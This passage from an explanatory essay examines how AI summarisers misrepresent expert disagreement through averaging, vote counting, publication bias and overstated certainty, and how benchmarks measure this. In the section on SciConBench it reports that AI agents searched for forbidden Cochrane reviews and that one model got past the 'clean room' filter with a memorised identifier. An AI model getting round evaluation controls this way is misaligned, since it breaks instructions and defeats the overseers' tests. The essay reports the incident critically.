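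The choice of biographies also removed some sources of disagreement. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only neutral ones, with instructions to reject descriptions such as "skeptical of", "a critic of" or "optimistic about". One excluded biography described an economist who was optimistic about American growth but worried about deflation in Europe. The panel therefore consisted of economists with different research interests but no declared opinions, so their similar forecasts are not surprising.

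Leaving out the biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa contrast this with an earlier study in which Hansen and colleagues simulated the American survey. Hansen and colleagues based their biographies on the real participants and found that removing the biographies made the forecasts worse. Neither result shows whether a panel of optimists, pessimists and critics of the central bank would have disagreed as much as real forecasters do.

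### Do language models average by nature?

Several researchers think that language models inherently blend different views. In *AI is (not) the new* (2026), Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton argue that an encyclopedia relies on the judgement of named editors, while a language model's synthesis relies on consensus in the statistical sense of a "central tendency across a distribution". They argue that claims appear in an answer because they are common patterns in the training text, and that blending them creates the appearance of an agreement that no group of people reached. Lahlou and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the mainstream tone of their AI-written review on food systems.

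Neither paper tests this explanation, and the way models learn does not obviously support it. A language model learns to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. If half the documents on the town's flood give 0.2 m and half give 1.4 m, a model that has learned them well should assign each figure about half the probability and 0.8 m almost none. Asked repeatedly, it would sometimes answer 0.2 m and sometimes 1.4 m. If it always chose the likeliest text, it would answer with whichever figure was slightly more common. Either way, it would omit one camp's view rather than average the two, and each reader would see the other camp's view presented as the answer.

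One part of Qadri and colleagues' argument applies here. They note that a model may give different answers on different runs, but a user who sees only one answer does not see "the model arguing with itself". That answer then leaves out disagreement that is present in the model's probabilities.

Averages could still enter in other ways. Many articles in the training text already report a mean or a middle view, which a model can repeat. Later training, in which people rate a model's answers, may reward moderate wording. A user who asks for "an overall picture" is more or less asking for a blend. All of these causes are avoidable, but each would need a different remedy.

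The experiments support a narrower claim than the general one. Iadisernia and Camassa's simulated economists disagreed far less than real ones, at least when they were all given the same figures. Kauk's 241 models also varied much less than AI researchers in their estimates of the risk from AI. But both studies asked models for their own forecasts, and models whose forecasts vary little might still summarise a disagreement correctly. The film experiment did ask for summaries, and its systems tended to swing from one side to the other.

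A more direct test would be to give a model documents from two camps with nothing in between, like the reports of the town's 20 experts, and ask it to summarise them many times. Each summary could include both figures, only one of them, or something near 0.8 m. Only the last would be averaging. Running the test with and without a request for an overall estimate would show how much of the averaging came from that request.

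## Majority framing: counting studies as votes

Majority framing reports only the most common position. This avoids the main fault of averaging, which can produce a position that no expert holds. Leaving out the other views does little harm when 97 of 100 experts agree, but does more as the majority shrinks.

The usual phrases don't show how large the majority is. "Most studies find a benefit" implies that somebody counted, but the share could be 51% or 99%, and the large, careful studies could all be in the minority. "Experts agree" suggests a survey, but if nobody has done one, the writer has probably guessed the experts' views from their papers. "The evidence suggests" implies that somebody weighed the studies, so it can be right even when most papers support the opposite conclusion, but it doesn't indicate any disagreement. "Seven of seventeen studies found a benefit" at least shows that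 ten did not.

An AI tool's choice among such phrases can be close to arbitrary. For *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, a tester asked the search tool Consensus three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is in pregnancy. Two answers stated that "some studies" had found no increased risk of low birth weight. The other credited this finding to "large studies and systematic reviews", which makes it sound nearly settled.

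### The Consensus Meter

For yes-or-no questions, Consensus also shows its tally of papers as a coloured bar, the Consensus Meter. The tool summarises at most 10, 20 or 50 papers, depending on the mode. In *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, Tay (2025) describes a search in the most thorough mode that returned 1,047 results. After the software removed duplicates, papers without abstracts and weak matches, 573 remained, and it used the top 50. For most paywalled papers, the model reads only the title and abstract.

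The earlier example about chess training and school performance also comes from Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. Several majority framings fit its tally of seven "yes", two "possibly", four "mixed" and four "no":

| Possible summary | Basis |
|---|---|
| "The most common finding is that chess helps" | 7 of 17, the largest category |
| "Most studies find at least a possible benefit" | 9 of 17 |
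| "Most studies do not find a clear benefit" | 10 of 17 |

The first two summaries would encourage a school to buy chess sets and the third would not. (Averaging would give something like "chess may help a little", which is roughly the position of the two "possibly" studies.)

The details behind the bar support the third summary. None of the seven "yes" studies was a randomised trial, a systematic review or a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. Studies of these kinds were among the more negative, and Tay concludes that the evidence as a whole points to no causal effect. To its credit, Consensus displays the study designs in each category, so a careful reader can spot the pattern, but someone who looks only at the bar will see that "yes" is the longest part.

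Consensus uses several signals of quality. According to OpenAI's *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025), a customer story based on interviews with Consensus, the tool gives no answer if no relevant study meets its quality threshold. A threshold can keep out weak papers, but every paper that passes still gets one vote. Consensus also marks papers from journals that do well on criteria such as blinding and randomisation, using a ranking by the company SciScore (2022). Tay objects that rigorous journals publish weak articles too, and that SciScore designed its criteria for biomedicine. Citation counts, which also affect the ranking, can favour an old positive result over the newer paper that refuted it.

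The McGill Office for Science and Society found that the meter can mislead even if the model reads every paper correctly. When the tester asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the meter pointed mostly to "yes", while the text beside it warned that there was not enough evidence in humans. A paper about mice can support a "yes", but most people who ask this question want to know about humans. The tester saw similarly skewed results for whether essential oils affect memory and whether fentanyl passes quickly through the skin. The article compares the meter to Rotten Tomatoes, where a new critic's verdict counts as much as an experienced one's.

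The wording of a question can also change which papers are counted. A question about the "benefits" of cupping produced a favourable answer, while one about the "scientific consensus" produced a sceptical answer based on different papers. Much of the criticism of such treatments appears in magazines and blogs, which the tool doesn't search.

These were informal tests from around September 2025, mostly in the free mode that reads ten abstracts, and the tool may well have improved since. The review *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic Research* found only five studies of the app, none of which compared its searches with those of other databases or AI tools. Nobody seems to know how often the meter misleads people. But some of its weaknesses come from counting studies as votes, so a better language model would not remove them.

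### More studies can make the count worse

Vote counting means answering a question by counting the studies on each side. In the standard version, which Viechtbauer (2016) outlines, a reviewer sorts studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and non-significant, then declares the largest category the winner. A result is statistically significant when it would be unlikely (usually less than a 5% chance) if there were no effect. According to *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, many authors consider this method "crude, flawed, and worthless". McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call it "unacceptable". Their chapter is in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical treatments.

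Vote-counting treats a non-significant result as a vote against the effect, even though the study may have been too small to detect it. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an invented example of three studies on ibuprofen and depression. All three estimate that the drug reduces symptoms by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but only one result is significant. The vote is therefore two to one for "no effect", even though the three estimates are nearly the same.

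A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. Suppose that an effect is real and each of n independent studies has a power of 30%. The probability that more than half of them find it is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k studies out of n. For ten studies, at least six must be significant, and the probability is about 4.7%. For twenty studies, at least eleven must be, and it falls to about 1.7%. With more studies, the significant share settles ever closer to 30%, so it becomes less and less likely to exceed half.

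If each study had 60% power, a majority would find the effect 63% of the time with ten studies and 76% of the time with twenty. Extra studies help only if the typical study is more likely than not to detect the effect. McKenzie and Brennan cite Hedges and Vevea's more general result that the power of vote counting tends towards zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

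Consensus sorts papers by their answers rather than by a significance test, so the calculation doesn't apply to it exactly. But researchers who get a non-significant result often write that they found no effect, and a language model that interprets their abstract correctly will classify the paper as a "no".

### Pooling the results

Meta-analysis avoids this problem by combining the measured effects instead of the verdicts. In its simplest form, each study contributes its estimate yᵢ and its standard error sᵢ, which indicates how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth because of chance. The pooled estimate is

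Σ(yᵢ / sᵢ²) / Σ(1 / sᵢ²)

and its standard error is 1 / √Σ(1 / sᵢ²). A precise study gets more weight than an imprecise one, and a non-significant study still contributes what it measured.

In a study with 30% power, the true effect is about 1.44 standard errors, but the estimate has to reach 1.96 to be significant. Pooling ten equally precise studies divides the standard error by √10, so the same effect is about 4.5 standard errors and very likely to be detected. The table compares the two methods on identical studies that all measure the same effect without bias.

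| Number of studies | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the pooled result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 1.7% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | about 0.001% | over 99.9% |

Pooling also gives the size of the effect. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reproduces a Cochrane analysis of two trials of Shanchol, a cholera vaccine. In one trial, vaccinated people had 0.24 times the risk of those given a placebo (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.30). In the other, they had 0.55 times the risk (0.41 to 0.74). A vote count would show only that both trials favour the vaccine. The pooled estimate is 0.36 times the risk (0.16 to 0.81).

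That interval is wide because the two trials disagree. The analysis attributes 95% of the variation between them to something other than chance, and the combined 0.36 is outside both trials' intervals. This is averaging again, although here readers can see the disagreement in the printed intervals. McKenzie and Brennan caution that a combined average can mislead when results differ this much, especially if some studies show benefit and others harm. They suggest considering a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in an individual study is expected to fall.

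In many disagreements, the studies can't be pooled. *Teaching Literature Reviewing for Software Engineering Research* (2024), which also rejects vote counting, explains that studies must measure the same or overlapping variables to be pooled, and that meta-analysis is rare in software engineering. The physicists who disagree about why cuprates superconduct have no common effect size to average.

### Papers that share their evidence

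These calculations assume that each study is separate evidence, but papers often report the same evidence. *MetaSyn* (2026), a test of AI systems on published meta-analyses, distinguishes a study from the articles that report it, because there may be several. A tool that counts papers could count a trial reported in four articles as four votes.

Suppose eight papers support a claim and four oppose it, but six of the eight analyse the same group of patients. Counting groups of patients instead of papers gives three for and four against, so the majority is now against the claim. The six papers may still be useful, for instance as checks on one another's statistics, but they can't show that the result would hold in other patients.

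Papers with different data can also share errors if they come from one laboratory or rely on the same instrument. If the errors of n equally precise studies have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.5, ten studies are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. The total can never reach two, however many more papers the laboratory publishes.

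Passing mentions, which made up most of the Spanish plume articles, inflate a count without adding evidence. Reviews cause the opposite problem, because a meta-analysis of thirty trials gets only one vote in a tally of papers. Some of those trials may also be counted individually.

Language models in general seem susceptible to repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and events, and attributed each version to an invented source. The models favoured versions attributed to government bodies and newspapers over those attributed to individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse that preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The experiment concerned facts such as dates of birth, and the models are now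 old, so it doesn't show how current systems treat research papers. A summariser with the same weakness would count the six papers on one group of patients as six separate confirmations.

### Results that stay unpublished

A count also misses unpublished studies. Positive results are published more often than null results, which show no detectable effect. This tendency is called publication bias. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, cites a study by Franco and colleagues that compared studies with strong results and studies with null results. The share that researchers wrote up was 60 percentage points higher for the strong results, and the share that reached publication was 40 points higher. Many of the null results were therefore never submitted to a journal. Even in published papers, negative findings are less likely to appear in the title or abstract, which may be all that a search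 tool reads.

To see how this affects a tally, suppose 60% of significant results and 20% of the rest end up in journals. The table shows what happens to 100 invented studies in each of three situations. "Flexible analysis" means researchers try several analyses and report whichever gives a positive result.

| Situation | Significant, of 100 | Published: significant | Published: not significant | Published share in favour |
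|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect, 30% power | 30 | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| No effect, flexible analysis | 30 | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| No effect, one planned analysis | 5 | 3 | 19 | at most 14% |

In the first row, publication bias cancels out the low power, and the majority is right by luck. The second row has the same published record but no effect. A reader who sees 18 papers against 14 can't tell which situation produced them.

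A project that repeated 100 published psychology studies suggests how large the distortion can be. According to the blog Replication Index, 97 of the original studies reported a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. A tally of the originals would have shown 97% in favour. A repeat can also miss a real effect, so the 36% is not the share of original findings that are true.

Chauhan argues that AI systems make the bias worse by retrieving positive papers, summarising them confidently and then rating confident summaries highly. That is plausible, but the paper's estimate that the distortion grows by a factor of 2.18 comes from multiplying three assumed numbers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), which Chauhan based loosely on related research but did not measure in a working system.

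Meta-analysis doesn't solve this problem either. If the null results are missing, the pooled effect will be too large, and its narrow interval will make it look more trustworthy than it is. Registries of planned trials help because a reviewer can look up which trials never reported their results.

### A defensible count

McKenzie and Brennan accept one kind of vote count when studies report too little for a meta-analysis. The reviewer counts how many estimates favour the treatment and how many favour the alternative, ignoring their size and significance. In the studies with 30% power, an estimate has about a 92% chance of pointing in the right direction. A sign test, which checks whether a split is too uneven to be chance, would detect the effect in about 83% of sets of ten such studies. Pooling the estimates would detect it in 99.5% of sets, while requiring a majority of the ten results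 to be significant would detect it in only 4.7%.

openMetaAnalysis' *Vote Counting with the Binomial Test and Wilson Confidence Interval Calculator* reproduces Cochrane's model wording for such a count. It states that 10 of 12 studies favoured midwife-led care on satisfaction, or 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 95% and a P value of 0.039. If the type of care made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The count is evidence that midwife-led care affects satisfaction, but not that the effect is large enough to matter.

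The chess tally can't support even that conclusion, because its categories come from a language model's classification of each paper's answer, not from the direction of a measured effect. Treating them as directions wouldn't help, because a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur about 55% of the time if "yes" and "no" were equally likely.

The tally does show that the papers disagree, and it gives readers several papers from each side to start with. Tay recommends using the meter as a "conversation starter" and checking whether the papers on one side are newer or better designed. A fair sentence about chess would be: "Of 17 studies found, seven reported a benefit, four reported none and six were unclear, and the best-designed studies were among the more negative."

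## Overstated certainty: findings reported more firmly than the evidence allows

A summary's wording can hide a disagreement. In one trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. A language model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. That description leaves out the dose, the comparison with placebo, the 26-week duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, all details a sceptical doctor would ask about.

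The model's sentence is a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no word such as "some" or "most" to show how much of the category it covers. "Children like sweets" is a generic, and one child who dislikes them doesn't refute it. "The drug works" is also vague about how many people the drug helps, so an expert who thinks it helps nearly everyone and one who thinks it helps a few could both accept the sentence. A summary that uses it therefore hides their disagreement.

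Dropping qualifiers can also create an apparent disagreement. For example, one trial might find that a drug helped adults and another that it did not help teenagers. These findings are compatible, but a summary that shortens them to "works" and "does not work" makes them seem to contradict each other.

### How often summaries broaden a claim

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles.

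Two researchers classed a text as "generalised" if it reported results using generics, the present tense, or recommendations for action. A summary overgeneralised if it had any of these features and its source did not, as when "patients improved" became "patients improve" or "doctors should prescribe it". A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

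Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many of the summaries were generalised for five of the models and three prompts.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

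Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstract summaries, it multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The prompt did not mention doses, populations or tense, so the experiment does not show that an instruction to preserve those details would fail. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, had a clearer benefit. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%.

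The broadened claims often kept a hedge such as "suggests" or "may". A check for confident tone, such as DeepTRACE's overconfidence label, could therefore miss them.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the AI summaries of full articles with summaries of the same 100 articles that experts had already written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of containing them were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts' summaries. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement because odds are not probabilities. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained generalised conclusions, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 76% of the AI summaries did, which is less than twice the share.

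Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of their models in March 2025, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The newer models mostly did worse than the older ones, but that doesn't show that later models continued to get worse.

### Whether an abstract is a fair baseline

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee's study mostly compares summaries with abstracts, which are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Scientists routinely use the discussion section to say what their results might mean for other people and settings, and readers expect a summary to do some of this too. A summary could therefore match the scientists' own conclusions and still be counted as an error. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a broader claim can be warranted. They measured whether summaries went beyond their sources and did not check the claims against the evidence.

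The objection is strong when applied to the change of tense, since "the drug lowers blood pressure" is a normal way to report a well-established result. It is weaker when applied to the full articles, because the Journal Watch writers were also summarising for busy readers and didn't broaden the claims much. Grawitch replies that a digest for clinicians is another narrow kind of writing. That is true, but the digest still shows that a useful summary can keep the limits on its claims.

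Summaries can also overstate certainty when they follow a paper's discussion section, where authors argue for their own reading of the data. A rival team might read the same data differently, so a summary that states the authors' interpretation as fact presents one side of that argument as the result.

Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the text of the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. This was an informal test on a single paper, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment on newer models.

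### How readers interpret generics

How much harm a generic does depends on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales for how widely they applied and how credible they were. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". The team also collected 50 sets of responses from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

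The table shows how each group's ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on the scale.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A biomedical researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" may mean something narrower than a lay reader understands. The gap is modest, about half a point. The models' ratings differ more, especially on credibility, but they measure questionnaire responses, not beliefs.

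Caution did not necessarily make a claim less convincing. Across all the groups, participants thought past-tense statements applied less widely than generics but found them very slightly more credible. They thought hedged statements also applied less widely than generics, and found them less credible. Some participants explained that "might" tells them almost nothing, since anything might be true.

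Human participants and ChatGPT-5 differed most clearly when asked how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Among the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic claim "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek, like the humans, mostly chose "this study suggests", so not all language models prefer generic claims.

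### The IPCC's confidence language

The IPCC has a standard vocabulary for how sure its authors are. Under its scheme, which *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) reproduces, authors separately assess the evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) and the degree of agreement among scientists. They can report both assessments, as in "limited evidence, high agreement", or combine them into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Separate terms express probability, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

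It is useful to rate evidence and agreement separately because one can be strong while the other is weak. Specialists may agree about something few of them have studied, or disagree about something hundreds of papers have examined. More data would help in the first case, but in the second the dispute may be about how to interpret the existing data. A combined label such as "medium confidence" can describe either case, so a reader who wants to know whether experts disagree needs the separate ratings.

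Even the combined labels contain information that a summary can easily lose. The IPCC's 2021 report said that a doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of eventual warming, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. A summary that gave just "2 to 5°C" would leave out this difference in confidence.

### Guessing the experts' confidence

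Lacombe and colleagues tested whether language models can tell how confident experts are. They collected 8,094 sentences from recent IPCC reports, each ending with a confidence label, then removed the labels and asked models to supply them. The models had four options because the reports contain almost no "very low confidence" statements. The best model in 2023, GPT-4 with four worked examples, got 47% of the 300 test sentences right. Three volunteers without climate expertise got 36%, and answering "high" every time would have scored 33%.

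The table shows GPT-4's results for each label. The average answer treats "low" as 0 and "very high" as 3.

| Correct label | Sentences | Labelled correctly | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 50 | 10% | 1.06 |
| Medium (1) | 100 | 61% | 1.41 |
| High (2) | 100 | 66% | 1.88 |
| Very high (3) | 50 | 18% | 1.98 |

Lacombe and colleagues emphasise the overconfidence on "low" and "medium" statements. But GPT-4 also understated the certainty of "very high" ones, and its average answers covered less than a third of the scale. Some of this is unavoidable, since a wrong answer to a "low" statement can only be too high. Still, the result looks more like a pull toward the middle of the scale than simple overconfidence. Someone who relied on these labels would think nearly everything in climate science was moderately certain.

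A follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), tested newer models on the same 300 sentences, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Without web search, the best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 48.7% of the time, barely better than GPT-4 two years earlier.

The team then varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could use to reason. It labelled 125 sentences correctly with no reasoning, 135 with a budget of between 64 and 192 tokens, 107 with 768 tokens, and 125 with the maximum of 24,576. Its overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second dataset, of expert judgements about what causes cancer, any reasoning reduced accuracy.

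These results justify doubting that more reasoning always helps, but not the paper's claim that it "consistently impairs" calibration. A little reasoning improved accuracy on the climate sentences, and the paper tested varying reasoning budgets on only one model. Its title also makes a generalization without qualifying it.

Wording alone can reveal a lot about how confident experts are. Instead of labeling the 300 sentences one by one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that looked for cues such as "very likely" or "suggest". The program scored 40.7%, higher than the human volunteers. Removing such words from a summary therefore removes clues to what the experts thought.

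Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3% when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. However, the IPCC reports are online with the labels attached, and the team describes no step to exclude them from the search results, so the model may have found the answers there. Looking up the answers would still help someone checking a climate claim, but it would not show that the model had weighed the evidence.

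The models did not write summaries in any of these tests. How well a model guesses a hidden label may not predict whether its summary would accurately report a visible one.

### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

Medical reviews allow a more realistic test because models can read the same studies as the experts. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model receives the relevant studies and chooses one of five answers. The studies are provided in full where the licence allows and as abstracts otherwise.

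| Answer | When it is correct |
|---|---|
| Higher | The reviewers reported an increase, even with a qualifier such as "may" |
| Lower | The reviewers reported a decrease, even with such a qualifier |
| No difference | The reviewers reported no difference, or no significant one |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers analysed the data but were too unsure to judge the effect |
| Insufficient data | The reviewers found no study with enough data to analyse |

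The 24 models ranged from small ones with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a DeepSeek model with 671 billion. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. For 53 of the questions, no model gave the correct answer.

The models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower". They did somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and all of them did poorly on "uncertain effect". Llama 3.3 70B was the best on "higher" and "lower", but its weak results on "no difference" and "insufficient data" lowered its overall score. A model that chooses "higher" or "lower" too readily would be expected to show this pattern.

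Even the better models rarely chose "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference", which reports a finding where the effect is unknown. One question compared daily COVID-19 testing of pupils' contacts with ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the study found 0.96 times as many symptomatic infections with testing. But the confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.22, so testing could have meant anything from a quarter fewer symptomatic infections to about a fifth more. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain, citing wide intervals and missing test data for staff. DeepSeek V3 also used the result for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

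A model can also overstate uncertainty by accurately reporting that studies disagree but missing that a proper analysis resolves the disagreement. In one case, two studies disagreed about whether leaving a drain in after surgery affects fluid build-up. DeepSeek V3 noted the conflict and answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the results and found no difference.

Like the request for accuracy, telling the models to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. A longer prompt with instructions to grade each study's design and strength before answering helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the strongest, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

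The paper concludes that models lack scepticism about weak studies. As evidence, it reports that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, supported the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study supported. Misreading a study could therefore lower both the apparent agreement and the model's score.

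MedEvidence also misses a common form of overstated certainty, in which a model exaggerates how well established an effect is. It counts both "may reduce" and "reduces" as "lower", so a model that turned the first into the second would get full marks. The annotators also discarded conclusions in which the reviewers reported a difference but said they were very unsure of it. The test is still good at detecting models that invent an effect.

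### Searching without the published answer

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, set a harder task, in which the AI system must also find the studies. Their benchmark, SciConBench, had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. Each question comes from the objectives of a Cochrane review, and the reviewers' conclusions are the reference answer. The system searches the web and answers in a paragraph.

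An AI system could find the Cochrane review and copy it. Jung recalls in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the systems searched for the reviews even though their instructions forbade it, so the team built a "clean room", software that filters what a system can see. It removes Cochrane's websites, web pages containing the word "Cochrane" or the review's title, and search results published after the review. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the filter by using a memorised identifier to request a review from a database, and the team then closed that gap.

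To score an answer, software splits it into atomic claims, and a language model compares these with the review. The two parts of the score are

precision = (share of claims the review supports) × (1 − share it contradicts)

recall = share of the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers

The final score, factual F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if precision and recall are both high. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the review supports five, contradicts two and does not mention three. The answer's precision is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If it covers three of the reviewers' ten conclusions, its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is about 0.34.

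Jung and colleagues tested eight systems on 268 reviews published too recently to be in their training data. OpenAI's o3-deep-research did best, with an average F1 of 0.337 without access to the published reviews and 0.508 with access. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, later reached 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, so the scoring method does not explain most of the gap between the systems' scores and a perfect score of 1.

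Overstated certainty accounts for some of the errors, but the score does not show how many. Jung and colleagues read 20 search logs closely and found that 18 contained mistakes in combining the evidence. These included presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was and inventing effect sizes. Elsewhere, systems reversed the direction of a treatment's effect, an error unrelated to tone.

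Products that people already use also made mistakes, even though they had access to the Cochrane reviews. OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, scored 0.522, and 50.8% of its answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, and 56.3% of its answers contained such a claim.

MedEvidence and SciConBench measure how closely a system matches the conclusions of one careful team, including its doubts, but not how well the system conveys disagreement among experts. Experts in a field may all agree that the evidence on a treatment is very uncertain, while a review that reports a clear benefit may have prominent critics. If an AI answer accurately mentioned those critics and the review did not, SciConBench would count the claim as unsupported and give the answer a lower precision score than one that repeated the review and ignored the critics.

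Two doctors scored whether reviews supported, contradicted or did not mention particular claims, and they gave the same answer 69% of the time. A third doctor settled the differences, and the final labels record only the result.

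## False balance, and whose views should count

Most of the errors described above make experts look more united than they are. False balance makes them look more divided. Anyone who writes a summary therefore needs a principle for deciding how much disagreement to report, and whose. One candidate is that a summary should convey the spread of views among the relevant experts. The argument for it has three steps:

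1. Readers who cannot judge the evidence themselves are right to treat expert opinion as evidence.
2. How confident they should be depends on the spread of expert opinion as well as its centre.
3. A summary that misstates the spread therefore misleads them.

The first step is hard to avoid. As Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, even scientists can't personally test everything a claim rests on, so they too rely on other people's reputations. But an expert's opinion is only good evidence if experts on that subject tend to be right. This is easier to establish for weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, than for people who forecast events a century away. A reader who has studied the same trials as the experts should also avoid counting those trials twice, once as data and once through the experts'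 opinions.

The second step depends on how often experts make the same mistakes. Suppose a reader has no view on a yes-or-no question and each expert has a 60% chance of being right. If the experts judge independently, each "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. A vote of 55 to 45 for yes then gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is implausibly high for such a close vote.

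Real experts share textbooks, data and teachers, so their errors can be correlated. By the earlier formula for papers with correlated errors, a hundred experts with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent ones. As a rough approximation, the table applies each split to a panel of nine.

| Split among 100 experts | Chance the majority is right, all independent | Chance the majority is right, worth nine |
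|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 98% | 59% |
| 75 to 25 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 97 to 3 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The spread matters in this example because the experts' opinions are not independent, which is also a common objection to counting experts. With a hundred independent experts, a reader would need to know little more than which side was larger. Many decisions depend on the difference between 59% and 97%, though some don't (most people would take an umbrella at either).

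The third step is partly a claim about how people read. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that false balance can mislead even people who reason well. If a respected broadcaster presents two experts who disagree, a listener who knows nothing else about the subject can reasonably infer that the evidence is divided. Whether readers are misled in practice has to be tested by experiment.

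### Climate change in the newspapers

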